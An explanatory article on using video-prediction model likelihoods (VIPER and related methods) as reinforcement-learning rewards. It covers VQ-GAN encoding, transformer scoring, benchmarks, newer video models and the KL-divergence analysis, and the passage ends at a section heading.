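# Video-prediction model likelihoods as reinforcement learning rewards

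## Background: learning from videos that carry no rewards or actions

A video prediction model is a neural network that takes the recent frames of a video and gives a probability distribution over the next frame. Researchers can train one on expert videos, which are recordings of the behaviour they want, and then feed it the frames that a learning agent produces. A frame gets a high probability if it is a likely continuation in an expert video, and a low one otherwise. The logarithm of that probability can replace a hand-written reward for the agent. The expert videos don't need to be labelled with actions or rewards. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Video Prediction Rewards (VIPER).

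### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step, it receives an observation, which here is an image, and chooses an action, such as a set of torques for a robot's joints. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The observation, action, reward and next observation make up one transition. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

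Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, so an agent can still gain by giving up some reward now for more later.

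Rewards can be dense or sparse, and *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes benchmark tasks of both kinds. In one dense task, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" earns a reward proportional to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second, so almost any change of gait changes the reward. In one sparse task, a simulated pendulum earns 1 when its pole is within 30 degrees of the vertical and 0 otherwise. Its motor has a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from the horizontal, so an agent that starts with the pole hanging down has to swing it back and forth several times before it earns any reward. Until then, good and bad attempts both earn 0.

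Sparse rewards are easy to write, but they make learning slow. Dense rewards take a lot of manual design, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Reward* that they may depend on information about the world's state that is hard to obtain on a real robot. They can also reward unintended behavior. Tassa and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to write tasks that an agent could solve in ways the designers had not intended, so they ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the design until the exploits stopped.

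Even a reward that measures the right outcome can leave most of the behaviour unspecified. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tennis return, in which rewarding the ball's landing position does not specify the approach, swing preparation or follow-through. Reward design also has to start again with each new task. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses this burden because robot policies now attempt so many tasks.

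A video of somebody doing a task well contains information about every moment of the task and is usually easy to collect, but it doesn't record the actions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes recording them by having a person move the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot logs its joint angles and torques. Ordinary footage, such as YouTube tutorials, has no such record. Researchers have dealt with this in three main ways: they infer the missing actions and copy them, train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's, or fit a generative model to the expert's behavior and reward the agent for behavior that is probable under the model.

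### Inferring the missing actions

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) describes a simple way to learn from a recording of an expert that doesn't include the expert's actions. The agent first acts at random and records which action led from each state to the next. It uses these records to fit an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and gives a distribution over the actions that could connect them. The method then applies this model to the expert's recording, takes the most probable action at each step, and trains a policy by supervised learning to produce that action in that state. Copying actions in this way is known as behavioural cloning. If the agent is allowed more practice, it can try out the new policy, refit the inverse model on the new data and repeat the process.

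The approach is attractive because the agent needs little or no practice after seeing the demonstration. Current methods based on it often replace real actions with latent actions, which are compact learned descriptions of what changed between two frames. In *ELA* (2026), for instance, one network infers the latent action from a pair of observations, a second uses it to predict the later observation, and a decoder turns the policy's latent actions into robot commands.

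The same visible change can correspond to several robot actions, as the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes, so the inferred labels may be wrong. With a cloned policy, one mispredicted action can also take the agent into states that no demonstration covers, where its next predictions are even worse, as Burnwal and colleagues describe.

### Adversarial imitation

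Adversarial imitation can learn without action labels by using a comparison between the agent and the expert as a reward. This approach grew out of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier called the discriminator estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or the agent. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) removed the need for actions by giving the discriminator a pair of successive states instead.

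In the usual form, the discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 on expert transitions and towards 0 on the agent's. The agent's reward is −ln(1 − D), so D = 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.11 and D = 0.9 gives about 2.30. Training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator has to find subtler differences as the agent improves. For any transition, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and agent's frequencies. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, this output is one half for every transition.

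The VIPER researchers compared their method against Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) built for animated characters. AMP trains a discriminator to score motion-capture transitions at +1 and the character's own at −1. It computes the reward from the score D as max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²], so scores of 1, 0 and −1 give rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. Adversarial training is notoriously unstable. AMP's most important remedy is a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real data points, which keeps the character from overshooting the motions it should settle on. AMP also trains the discriminator on stored older transitions so that it doesn't fit only the latest batch.

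In its original setting, AMP supplied only the style of movement. A separate, hand-written reward specified the task, such as reaching a target, and the discriminator received joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet. Escontrela and colleagues ran their variants of AMP on raw pixels with no task reward, which is a more demanding setting than the one it was designed for.

Adversarial imitation is still under active development. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), for example, weights the expert's transitions by whether the robot could physically perform them. But relying on a classifier has drawbacks. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) argue in *Imitation by Predicting Observations* that a classifier can focus on differences that have nothing to do with the task, and small ones are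 common because the laboratory where a robot's training data comes from rarely looks exactly like the place where the robot will work. Every new policy also needs a new classifier and access to the whole motion dataset, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

### Rewarding probable frames

The remaining option is to model the expert alone. A generative model estimates the probability of the next observation, given that the expert is acting, whereas a classifier estimates the probability that an observation came from the expert. Because the generative model needs no examples from the agent, researchers can train it once, freeze it, and use the same reward function throughout. The likelihood reward is the log-probability that the frozen model assigns to the agent's latest frame.

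In VIPER, one transition of the running cheetah goes through these steps:

1. The agent receives the current frame xₜ, and its policy chooses an action aₜ.
2. The simulator applies the action and renders the next frame, xₜ₊₁.
3. The video prediction model takes the last few frames as context and computes ln p(xₜ₊₁ | earlier frames). If the legs are about where an expert's would be after the same run-up, the value is high. If the cheetah has tumbled on to its back, it is low.
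4. The program adds an exploration bonus, an extra reward for transitions that are new to the agent or that its own models predict poorly, multiplied by a weight called beta.
5. It stores the frame, the action, the total reward and the next frame in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm draws transitions from the buffer and updates the policy, making actions that lead to higher returns more probable.

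The video model never receives the actions, so it can learn from footage that has no action labels. The agent learns by trial and error which torques lead to frames to which the model assigns high probability. During training, the model only scores existing frames and does not have to generate video. Escontrela and colleagues note that this is much faster than having a video model generate a plan and then inferring the actions to carry it out.

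The drawback is that the reward measures resemblance to the expert rather than success at the task. Liang and colleagues make this distinction in their survey, which excludes video generators that have no separate component for judging the task, because predicted observations describe what is probable or feasible, not whether the robot has completed the task. A likelihood reward tracks the task only to the extent that behavior that looks like the expert's also completes it.

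### Likelihood, entropy and divergence with a biased coin

A biased coin can illustrate how log-likelihoods provide rewards. Suppose the expert's coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The probability of the sequence heads, heads, tails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Its log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.081, or −2.513, which is also the sum of the logarithms for the three tosses, −0.105, −0.105 and −2.303. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log-likelihood of a whole video splits into one term per frame, and each term can be the reward for one step. Tails, the rarer outcome, lowers the log-likelihood by as much as about 22 heads.

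Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p. The expert's coin has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A fair coin has 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that always lands heads has zero.

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p when outcomes are drawn from one distribution and p is taken from another. Here the outcomes come from the agent's coin and p comes from the expert's. Subtracting the agent's entropy from this cross-entropy gives the KL divergence from the agent's distribution to the expert's, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

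| Agent's coin | Entropy | Cross-entropy with the expert's coin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Heads 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Always heads | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

When an agent's reward is the log-likelihood, its average reward is the negative cross-entropy. If the expert is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the model has learned that probability, a coin that always lands heads gets the highest average reward, −0.105 per toss, while a perfect copy of the expert gets −0.325. Maximising likelihood is therefore a different aim from matching the expert, and VIPER includes an exploration bonus partly to bring the two closer together.

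### The benchmarks and the main methods

Five collections of tasks supply most of the evidence on likelihood rewards and their close relatives:

- DeepMind Control, the home of the cheetah and the pendulum, gives rewards between 0 and 1 over episodes of 1,000 steps, so the highest possible undiscounted return is 1,000.
- Atari refers to the games of the Atari 2600 console, hundreds of which became available to learning agents through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012).
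- RLBench, by James, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *RLBench*, has 100 hand-designed tasks for a simulated robot arm, from reaching a target to placing a tray in an oven, with a motion planner that can produce any number of demonstrations.
- Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, and *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version, measures agents by their rate of success.
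- Adroit, which goes back to *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom for jobs such as hammering a nail, turning a pen and opening a door.

Rewarding an agent for observations that are probable under a model of the expert predates VIPER. In 2021, Jaegle and colleagues published FORM (Future Observation Reward Model), which used internal states such as joint positions instead of video. Its reward was the log-likelihood under the expert model minus the log-likelihood under a second model fitted to the agent's own behaviour. VIPER applied the approach to raw video in 2023, on 28 tasks from DeepMind Control, Atari and RLBench. In December 2023, Huang and colleagues published Diffusion Reward, which they tested on Meta-World and Adroit. It bases the reward on how uncertain the video model's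 prediction is, rather than on how probable the agent's frame is. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which uses VIPER's log-likelihood but first translates the agent's frames into the visual style of the expert's videos, for cases where the two look different.

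## How a video model assigns a likelihood to a frame

A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 intensities, and predicting them one at a time would be slow. VIPER therefore uses an image encoder to compress each new frame into a small grid of codes, discrete symbols that each describe one patch of the image. A transformer then gives a probability for each code in the new frame, based on the codes that came before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the frame's likelihood reward.

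### From pixels to codes

The encoder belongs to a VQ-GAN (vector-quantised generative adversarial network), a kind of image compressor that Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). At its centre is a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The codebooks in VIPER have 1,024 entries of 64 numbers each. Compressing a frame takes three steps:

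1. A convolutional network turns the frame into a grid of vectors, roughly one per patch.
2. The program replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook.
3. It records that entry's position in the list, a whole number from 0 to 1,023. This number is the code.

A decoder network turns the codes back into an image, and training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codebook together so that the decoded image resembles the original. An earlier design, the VQ-VAE, measured resemblance by squared pixel error. Esser and colleagues replaced this with a perceptual loss, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and added a discriminator that learns to tell real patches from reconstructed ones. With these changes, images still looked good under heavier compression.

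For DeepMind Control, Escontrela and colleagues compressed each frame into an 8×8 grid of 64 codes, each covering about 8×8 pixels. For Atari and RLBench they used a 16×16 grid of 256 codes, because those images have more complicated textures. Each code is one of 1,024 and takes 10 bits to store, so a DeepMind Control frame shrinks from 98,304 bits to 640, and an Atari frame to 2,560. They trained one VQ-GAN for each benchmark suite, for 200,000 steps.

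### Predicting the codes in order

The transformer follows the design that Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described in *VideoGPT*. They preferred a likelihood-based model to an adversarial one because the likelihood objective is well understood and easy to optimise and evaluate. Their encoder compressed video over time as well as space, whereas VIPER compresses each frame separately, as Seo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did in *HARP*. The main benefit in *HARP* was being able to reuse an encoder already trained on ordinary photographs. Separate compression also suits a reward, because each frame has its own codes and can have its own score.

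The transformer processes the codes in raster order, left to right along each row of the grid, from the top row to the bottom. At each position it outputs 1,024 probabilities, one for each entry in the codebook. A mask blocks information from later positions, so each prediction depends only on earlier codes. Training raises the log-probability of the code that comes next in the expert videos.

As with the coin tosses, the log-likelihood of a video with frames x₁ to x_T is a sum of one term per frame, except that each term now depends on the frames before it:

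ln p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The same rule applies within a frame. If zₜⁱ is the i-th code of frame t, then

ln p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ ln p(zₜⁱ | zₜ¹, …, zₜⁱ⁻¹, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where i runs from 1 to 64 or from 1 to 256. A transformer can only process a limited number of codes at once, so VIPER drops all but the last k frames from the condition:

ln p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≈ ln p(zₜ | zₜ₋ₖ, …, zₜ₋₁)

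Here k is the context length. The window slides forward one frame at each step. At the start of an episode there are fewer than k earlier frames, and the first frame has no context. In one RLBench task, for example, the simulator places a saucepan randomly at the start of each episode. Escontrela and colleagues found that the model was rightly very uncertain about the objects' positions in the first frame.

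### Why the score is a likelihood of codes and not of pixels

In principle, many different grids of codes could give rise to the same frame, so the exact likelihood of its pixels is a sum over all of them:

p(xₜ | past) = Σ_z p(xₜ | z) p(z | past)

With 64 codes and 1,024 options for each, this sum has about 5 × 10¹⁹² terms. Escontrela and colleagues instead use the probability of the single grid the encoder produces for the frame. Their agents' results suggest that this probability is enough to capture how the scenes move.

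Because the model scores codes instead of pixels, two frames with different pixels but the same codes get the same score after the same history. This filters out some visual noise, but it can also hide details that matter. Each code's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the highest possible reward is therefore zero. The score is a sum over the grid of codes, so its scale depends on the grid's size. The sum for an Atari frame has four times as many terms as the sum for a DeepMind Control frame, so a reward of −50 is a much worse result for DeepMind Control's cheetah than for Atari's Pong.

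### The settings in VIPER

Escontrela and colleagues used similar transformers for all the benchmarks:

| Setting | DeepMind Control | Atari | RLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes per frame | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Frames per sequence | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Frame skip | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Codes per sequence | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Transformer layers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden dimension | 256 | 512 | 256 for one task, 512 for many |
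| Training steps | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

A frame skip of 4 means that the model receives every fourth frame, so four frames span 13 simulator steps. Escontrela and colleagues used this setting on RLBench because the model tended to favour a motionless arm at the full frame rate. The setting for DeepMind Control is less clear because the paper lists a frame skip of 1, but the example command in their released code names a model with 16 frames and a skip of 4. That model covers 61 steps, compared with 16 at a skip of 1.

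One transformer handles all 15 DeepMind Control tasks, and another handles all seven Atari games. Each receives a task label so that it doesn't have to infer from the frames alone which task's expert to predict. The transformer's normalisation layers rescale its internal signals to a standard range, then multiply them by a gain and add a bias. The label determines which gains and biases are used, because each task has its own learned set. Yan and colleagues had used this technique for different classes of video. For RLBench, the researchers trained both single-task models and a multi-task one.

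Eight layers is a modest depth. Yan and colleagues varied the depth of their own transformer on videos of a robot pushing objects. Going from two layers to eight improved both the likelihoods and the quality of the generated clips. Going from eight to 16 improved the likelihoods again, from 2.39 to 2.05 bits per dimension (lower is better), but not the clips. So one video model can give better likelihoods than another without producing better-looking video, and a reward depends on the likelihoods.

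### Why scoring is cheaper than generating

When VIPER scores a frame, all the frame's codes are already available, so the transformer can compute the predicted distribution at every position in one forward pass. VIPER then looks up the probability of each code that occurred and adds the logarithms of these probabilities.

Generation is slower because the transformer can't predict a code until the program has sampled the ones before it. *MaskGIT* (2022) notes that this process can't be parallelised, which makes it very slow for images. A DeepMind Control frame takes 64 successive predictions, and an Atari frame takes 256. A plan of 15 DeepMind Control frames would take 960.

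The reward adds some computation because the transformer has to run at every environment step. Escontrela and colleagues scored frames from several environments in one batch and found only a small decrease in training speed. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor, an Nvidia V100 for DeepMind Control and an A100 for Atari and RLBench. The video models trained on machines roughly equivalent to four V100s.

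### A worked example with 64 codes

Suppose the model scores a frame of 64 codes in which the cheetah runs across a plain background. The table shows three possible results.

| Probabilities of the codes | Calculation | Log-likelihood in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 at 0.99 | 64 × ln 0.99 | −0.64 |
| 60 at 0.99 and 4 at 0.2 | 60 × ln 0.99 + 4 × ln 0.2 | −7.04 |
| All 64 at 1/1,024 (uniform guessing) | 64 × ln (1/1,024) | −443.6 |

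In the first case, the model predicts every code well. In the second, the four codes that cover a moving leg are harder to predict. These codes make up 6% of the frame but account for 91% of its score. A single code with a probability of 1/1,024 lowers the frame's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats, slightly more than the four leg codes together.

A few patches can dominate the reward, which is useful if they show the part of the scene that the agent controls. To see where the low likelihoods fall, Escontrela and colleagues enlarged the grid of code likelihoods to the size of the frame and displayed it as a brightness map. In an Atari game with random play, the model gave lower likelihoods to the regions around the ball. It had trained only on expert games and could not predict what would happen after bad moves.

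But the sum gives every patch equal weight, whether or not it matters for the task. If the probability of each of the 60 background codes in the example fell from 0.99 to 0.95, perhaps because of a slight change in the lighting, the frame's log-likelihood would drop by about 2.5 nats. That is more than a third of the penalty for the leg, even though every background code is still easy to predict.

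Raster order also affects where a penalty appears. If the leg is in an unexpected place, the first code that shows it will have a low probability. The transformer can then use that code to predict the rest of the leg, so the later codes may have fairly high probabilities. A dark spot on the brightness map therefore marks where the misplaced leg first appears in raster order, and may not cover the whole leg.

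Very improbable codes are a bigger problem for scoring than for generation, where a program can avoid them. Seo and colleagues sampled only from the ten most probable codes at each position, and their predicted videos improved. On a set of driving videos, their error measure fell from 578 to 483. A reward has to use every code in the agent's frame, and an untrained agent produces many codes that are rare in expert videos. The model has the least evidence about these codes, so a large part of the reward early in training depends on its least reliable estimates.

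### Small objects lost in compression

This scoring method assumes that the codes contain the objects that matter. Escontrela and colleagues warn that too small a code grid can fail to represent important parts of a scene, such as the ball in the Atari game Breakout, which the player bounces off a paddle to hit a wall of bricks. If compression removes the ball, two frames with the ball in different places can have identical codes and get identical scores. A missed ball then can't affect the reward until something larger on the screen changes.

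The VQ-GAN's training does little to prevent it from leaving out small objects. An object that covers four pixels takes up about 0.1% of a 64×64 frame, so omitting it barely changes the average reconstruction error. The discriminator is also unlikely to penalize the omission, because a patch of empty background is realistic. Esser and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse once compression passed a point that depended on the dataset.

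A finer grid would help, but going from 8×8 to 16×16 codes quadruples the length of every sequence. Standard transformers compare all pairs of positions, so the number of comparisons rises 16-fold. Keeping the sequence the same length instead leaves room for only a quarter as many frames. Escontrela and colleagues report that the balance between code size and context length significantly affects the quality of the reward.

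### Tests of other model types and context lengths

VIPER can use any video model that gives a likelihood for each frame, so Escontrela and colleagues replaced VideoGPT with two alternatives on DeepMind Control tasks. VideoGPT gave the best results, followed by a model based on BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) and then MaskGIT.

MaskGIT generates images by filling in a blank grid of codes. It predicts all the missing codes at once, keeps the most confident predictions, and repeats the process, typically about eight times. In the VIPER test, a MaskGIT model of similar size to VideoGPT predicted the codes within each frame this way but still processed the frames in order. Agents trained on its likelihoods did much worse than those trained on VideoGPT's. The model also needed as many as eight forward passes per frame, which made the reward about 8 times slower to compute and training as a whole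 about 2.5 times slower. If nothing else about training changed, these figures imply that computing the VideoGPT reward took about a fifth of the training time.

The researchers suggest that MaskGIT did badly because predicting codes in parallel gives noisier likelihoods. *Muse* (2023), which describes an image generator of the same family, says that parallel prediction assumes many codes are independent of one another once the others are known. Suppose that a leg spans two patches and is equally likely to be forward or back, so the two codes must agree. VideoGPT gives the first code a probability of 0.5 and the second nearly 1, for a total of −0.69 nats. If the codes disagree, the second gets a probability near zero and the score is extremely low. A model that predicts both codes at once gives each option 0.5, so all four combinations score −1.39 and a broken leg gets the same reward as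 a whole one. A more general problem, described in *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025), is that the training loss of masked models gives only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

The BYOL model encodes each frame as a vector instead of codes, and a recurrent network predicts the vectors of several future frames without assigning probabilities. The targets come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors after both have been scaled to length 1, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 4 for opposite directions. To score a frame, the program sums the losses of all predictions of it made from different earlier moments and negates the total. The original version rewarded exploration, so agents received more reward for frames it predicted badly. VIPER's version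 gives more reward for frames it predicts well, and it removes the actions from the model's inputs.

Escontrela and colleagues attribute BYOL's middling results to its deterministic design. BYOL makes one prediction for each future frame, so it can't represent two outcomes that are both likely, and its predictions are accurate for only a few steps. Agents trained on it often ended up holding still.

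Giving the VideoGPT model a longer context improved the agents' performance, though each increase helped less than the one before. A single frame of the cheetah shows its pose but not its speed or direction. Two frames are enough to estimate both, and several more can show where the animal is in its stride. With no context, the reward depends only on how common each frame is in the expert videos, so on many tasks it would favour standing still.

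### Video models in 2025 and 2026

Video generators have since become far larger. VIPER's transformer handles at most 16 frames of 64×64 pixels. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance Seed introduced in July 2026 (*One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*), can generate 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass. But most of the newer models can't directly replace VideoGPT in VIPER, because they don't give an exact likelihood for each frame.

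Gu, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *STARFlow-V* that video generation has largely converged on diffusion models. *MMPhysVideo* (2026) describes a typical design. An encoder compresses the video over both space and time into continuous numbers instead of discrete codes. During training, a network learns to estimate random noise added to these numbers. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

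Calculating the exact likelihood of a video under such a model takes too much computation to be practical. For one common type, *ReWorld* (2026) explains that the calculation has to follow the entire path from noise to video, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Researchers use the denoising error instead. They add noise to the video and measure how well the network recovers the noise or the clean video. A low error suggests a high likelihood. *LikePhys* (2025) uses this error to test whether video models favour physically plausible clips over implausible ones, and *ReWorld* uses it to train a video generator.

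The substitute is cruder than VideoGPT's score. *SHIFT* (2026) lists two approximations in it: the error corresponds to a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the usual version weights all noise levels equally. The error also depends on the noise drawn, so a steady estimate needs several passes through the network. In the worked example, the reward for a well-placed leg was a difference of about 6 nats, which random variation in the estimate could easily hide.

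Many diffusion models also remove noise from all the frames together, so later frames influence earlier ones and there is no separate probability for each new frame given the past. Gu and colleagues describe newer diffusion models that process frames in order. Compressing a video across time causes another problem, because the agent needs a reward at every step but one set of compressed numbers may cover several frames.

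Researchers who want rewards from diffusion models have therefore tended to use other scores. Diffusion Reward measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the agent's frames with a goal in the compressed space of a large video model.

Normalising flows are the main recent alternative that does give exact likelihoods. A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps data x to a vector with a simple distribution p₀, such as a Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then

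ln p(x) = ln p₀(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. STARFlow-V applies this to video at 480p, and its likelihood splits into one factor per frame given the earlier ones, as VIPER requires. However, the flow works on the output of a separate encoder that compresses over space and time. Its likelihood therefore belongs to the compressed video and not to the pixels, and each "frame" in the formula can stand for several real ones.

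*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the encoder itself invertible. The original image can always be recovered from its encoding, so a small object such as the Breakout ball can't be lost in compression. The model gives an exact likelihood for the next observation, apart from a little noise that training adds to the images. However, choosing one action plan in a block-pushing task took about 10 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for a model with a compact encoding. Scoring an existing frame should be much faster, since it doesn't involve simulating many possible futures.

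A flow's score would also behave differently as a reward. Flows give probability densities over continuous values, and a density can be greater than 1. If the model predicts a number with a standard deviation of 0.01 and is exactly right, that number adds 3.7 nats to the log-likelihood. The reward would no longer be capped at zero, and a still, predictable background could produce a large positive reward. Adding noise to the training images limits this by keeping the correct predictions from becoming arbitrarily narrow.

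Another obstacle to using Li and colleagues' model for VIPER is that it needs the action at every step, both in training and in use, and expert videos don't record actions. This requirement is common in current work. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that video models are mostly used to plan, simulate and generate training data, and describes models that take actions as input as the most important kind for controlling robots. Such models predict what will follow from a given action, whereas a likelihood reward needs a model of what an expert would do next.

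## The reward formula and the distribution-matching objective behind it

For the step from frame xₜ to frame xₜ₊₁, VIPER's reward is

rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ) + β bₜ

where bₜ is the exploration bonus. The likelihood reward accounts for one of the two terms in the KL divergence between the agent's videos and the expert's. The missing term is the entropy of the agent's videos, and leaving it out changes which behaviour is optimal.

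### The training loop

The agent trains in the loop described earlier for the cheetah: act, observe, score, store and update. Only the scoring step differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies rₜ. VIPER can therefore work with many learning algorithms, and Escontrela and colleagues paired it with two. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on sequences the model generates. This model also learns to predict the stored rewards, so the video model doesn't have to score the generated frames. DrQ has no model of the environment. It learns to estimate the return of each action from stored transitions, and it randomly shifts the images by a few pixels so that the network doesn't rely on exact positions.

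The video model is frozen, so the likelihood of a stored transition never changes. The program can compute it once and reuse it. The exploration bonus does change, since a transition that is new to the agent early in training may be familiar later.

Beta has to suit the scale of the log-likelihoods, which depends on the size of the code grid. A bonus that matters on DeepMind Control may therefore be negligible on Atari. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch hurt VIPER in their tests on Meta-World and Adroit. They also gave every agent the sparse task reward, but VIPER did worse than an agent that had only that reward and an exploration bonus. A VIPER variant with standardised log-likelihoods did better, especially at pushing a coffee cup and turning a pen, but still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

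### The two terms of the KL divergence

Let q be the distribution over whole videos x = (x₁, …, x_T) that the agent produces, and let p be the distribution that the video model has learned from the expert. If the model is accurate, perfect imitation means that q = p. The KL divergence from q to p is

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

= −E_q[ln p(x)] − (−E_q[ln q(x)])

= H(q, p) − H(q)

where E_q is the average over the agent's videos, H(q, p) is the cross-entropy and H(q) is the entropy of q. The agent can reduce the divergence in two ways. It can lower the cross-entropy by producing videos that are more probable under the expert model, or it can raise the entropy by producing more varied videos.

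The likelihood reward handles the cross-entropy. The log-probability of a video is a sum over its frames, so

−H(q, p) = E_q[ln p(x₁)] + E_q[Σₜ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

The policy does not affect the first frame, so the first term is constant. The second term is the expected sum of the likelihood rewards, apart from two approximations: the video model uses only the last k frames, and the agent discounts later rewards.

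The order of q and p matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. In the earlier coin example, the divergence from the coin that always landed heads to the expert's coin was only 0.105. In the other direction it is infinite, because the expert sometimes gets tails and the always-heads coin never does. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) therefore penalises an agent heavily for doing things the expert wouldn't, but much less for leaving out some of what the expert does. Jaegle and colleagues chose this direction because a reinforcement learning agent learns from its own trajectories, which are samples from q.

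### The optimum without the entropy term

Suppose that the agent could produce any distribution over videos. With both terms, it would maximise

E_q[ln p(x)] + H(q) = −KL(q ‖ p) ≤ 0

The maximum is zero, and the agent reaches it only when q = p. The best policy therefore reproduces the expert's distribution exactly, including how often the expert performs each behavior.

Without the entropy term, the agent maximises

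E_q[ln p(x)] = Σₓ q(x) ln p(x)

≤ Σₓ q(x) ln p(x*)

= ln p(x*)

where x* is the most probable video under the expert model. The second line holds because no video has a higher log-probability than x*, and the third because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1. The agent reaches this maximum only if it produces x* every time, or chooses among several videos that tie for first place.

The most probable sequence can be one that the expert almost never produces. If the expert tosses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. In videos, the most probable sequence can similarly show very predictable behaviour, such as holding still.

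The entropy term can also have a weight between zero and one. If the agent maximises E_q[ln p(x)] + λH(q), the best distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/λ)

At λ = 1, this distribution is the expert's, and as λ approaches zero, it concentrates on x*. For the coin, λ = 0.5 gives heads a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. Beta has a similar role in VIPER, but VIPER's exploration bonus measures novelty or prediction error, not entropy, so in general no value of beta makes copying the expert exactly optimal.

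Rewarding the policy for choosing varied actions, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, doesn't supply the missing term either, because H(q) is the entropy of the videos and different actions can lead to the same frame. For example, a robot arm pressed against a wall may apply many different torques without changing the video.

The two objectives agree if the expert does the same thing every time and the environment is deterministic. All the probability then falls on one video, and copying the expert is the same as producing the most probable sequence. The more the expert's videos vary, the more the objectives can differ.

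### Randomness in the environment

Expert videos can vary because the expert behaves differently from one to the next, or because the environment is random. Both the policy and the environment affect the probability of the agent's next frame:

q(xₜ₊₁ | past) = Σₐ π(a | past) P(xₜ₊₁ | past, a)

Here π is the policy, and P describes how the environment responds to each action. The entropy of the next frame splits in a similar way:

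H(frame | past) = I(frame; action | past) + H(frame | past, action)

The term I is the mutual information, which measures how much the new frame reveals about the action. It is high if the agent varies its actions and those actions have visibly different results. The last term is the randomness that remains in the new frame once the action is known.

Suppose a ball in a game bounces left or right with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Even if the agent copies the expert perfectly, each bounce lowers its likelihood reward by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the full KL divergence, the bounce also adds 0.69 nats to the agent's entropy, which cancels the penalty. The likelihood reward has no entropy term, so the penalty remains.

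If every policy leads to the same number of bounces, the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the agent can avoid the ball, the likelihood reward encourages it to, even if the expert plays with the ball constantly.

The entropy term doesn't make randomness attractive in itself. If the agent enters a noisy part of the environment that the expert never visited, its entropy rises, but the cross-entropy rises by more because the expert model assigns very low probabilities to the frames there. The two terms cancel only where the agent's outcomes are as frequent as the expert's.

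### FORM estimates both terms

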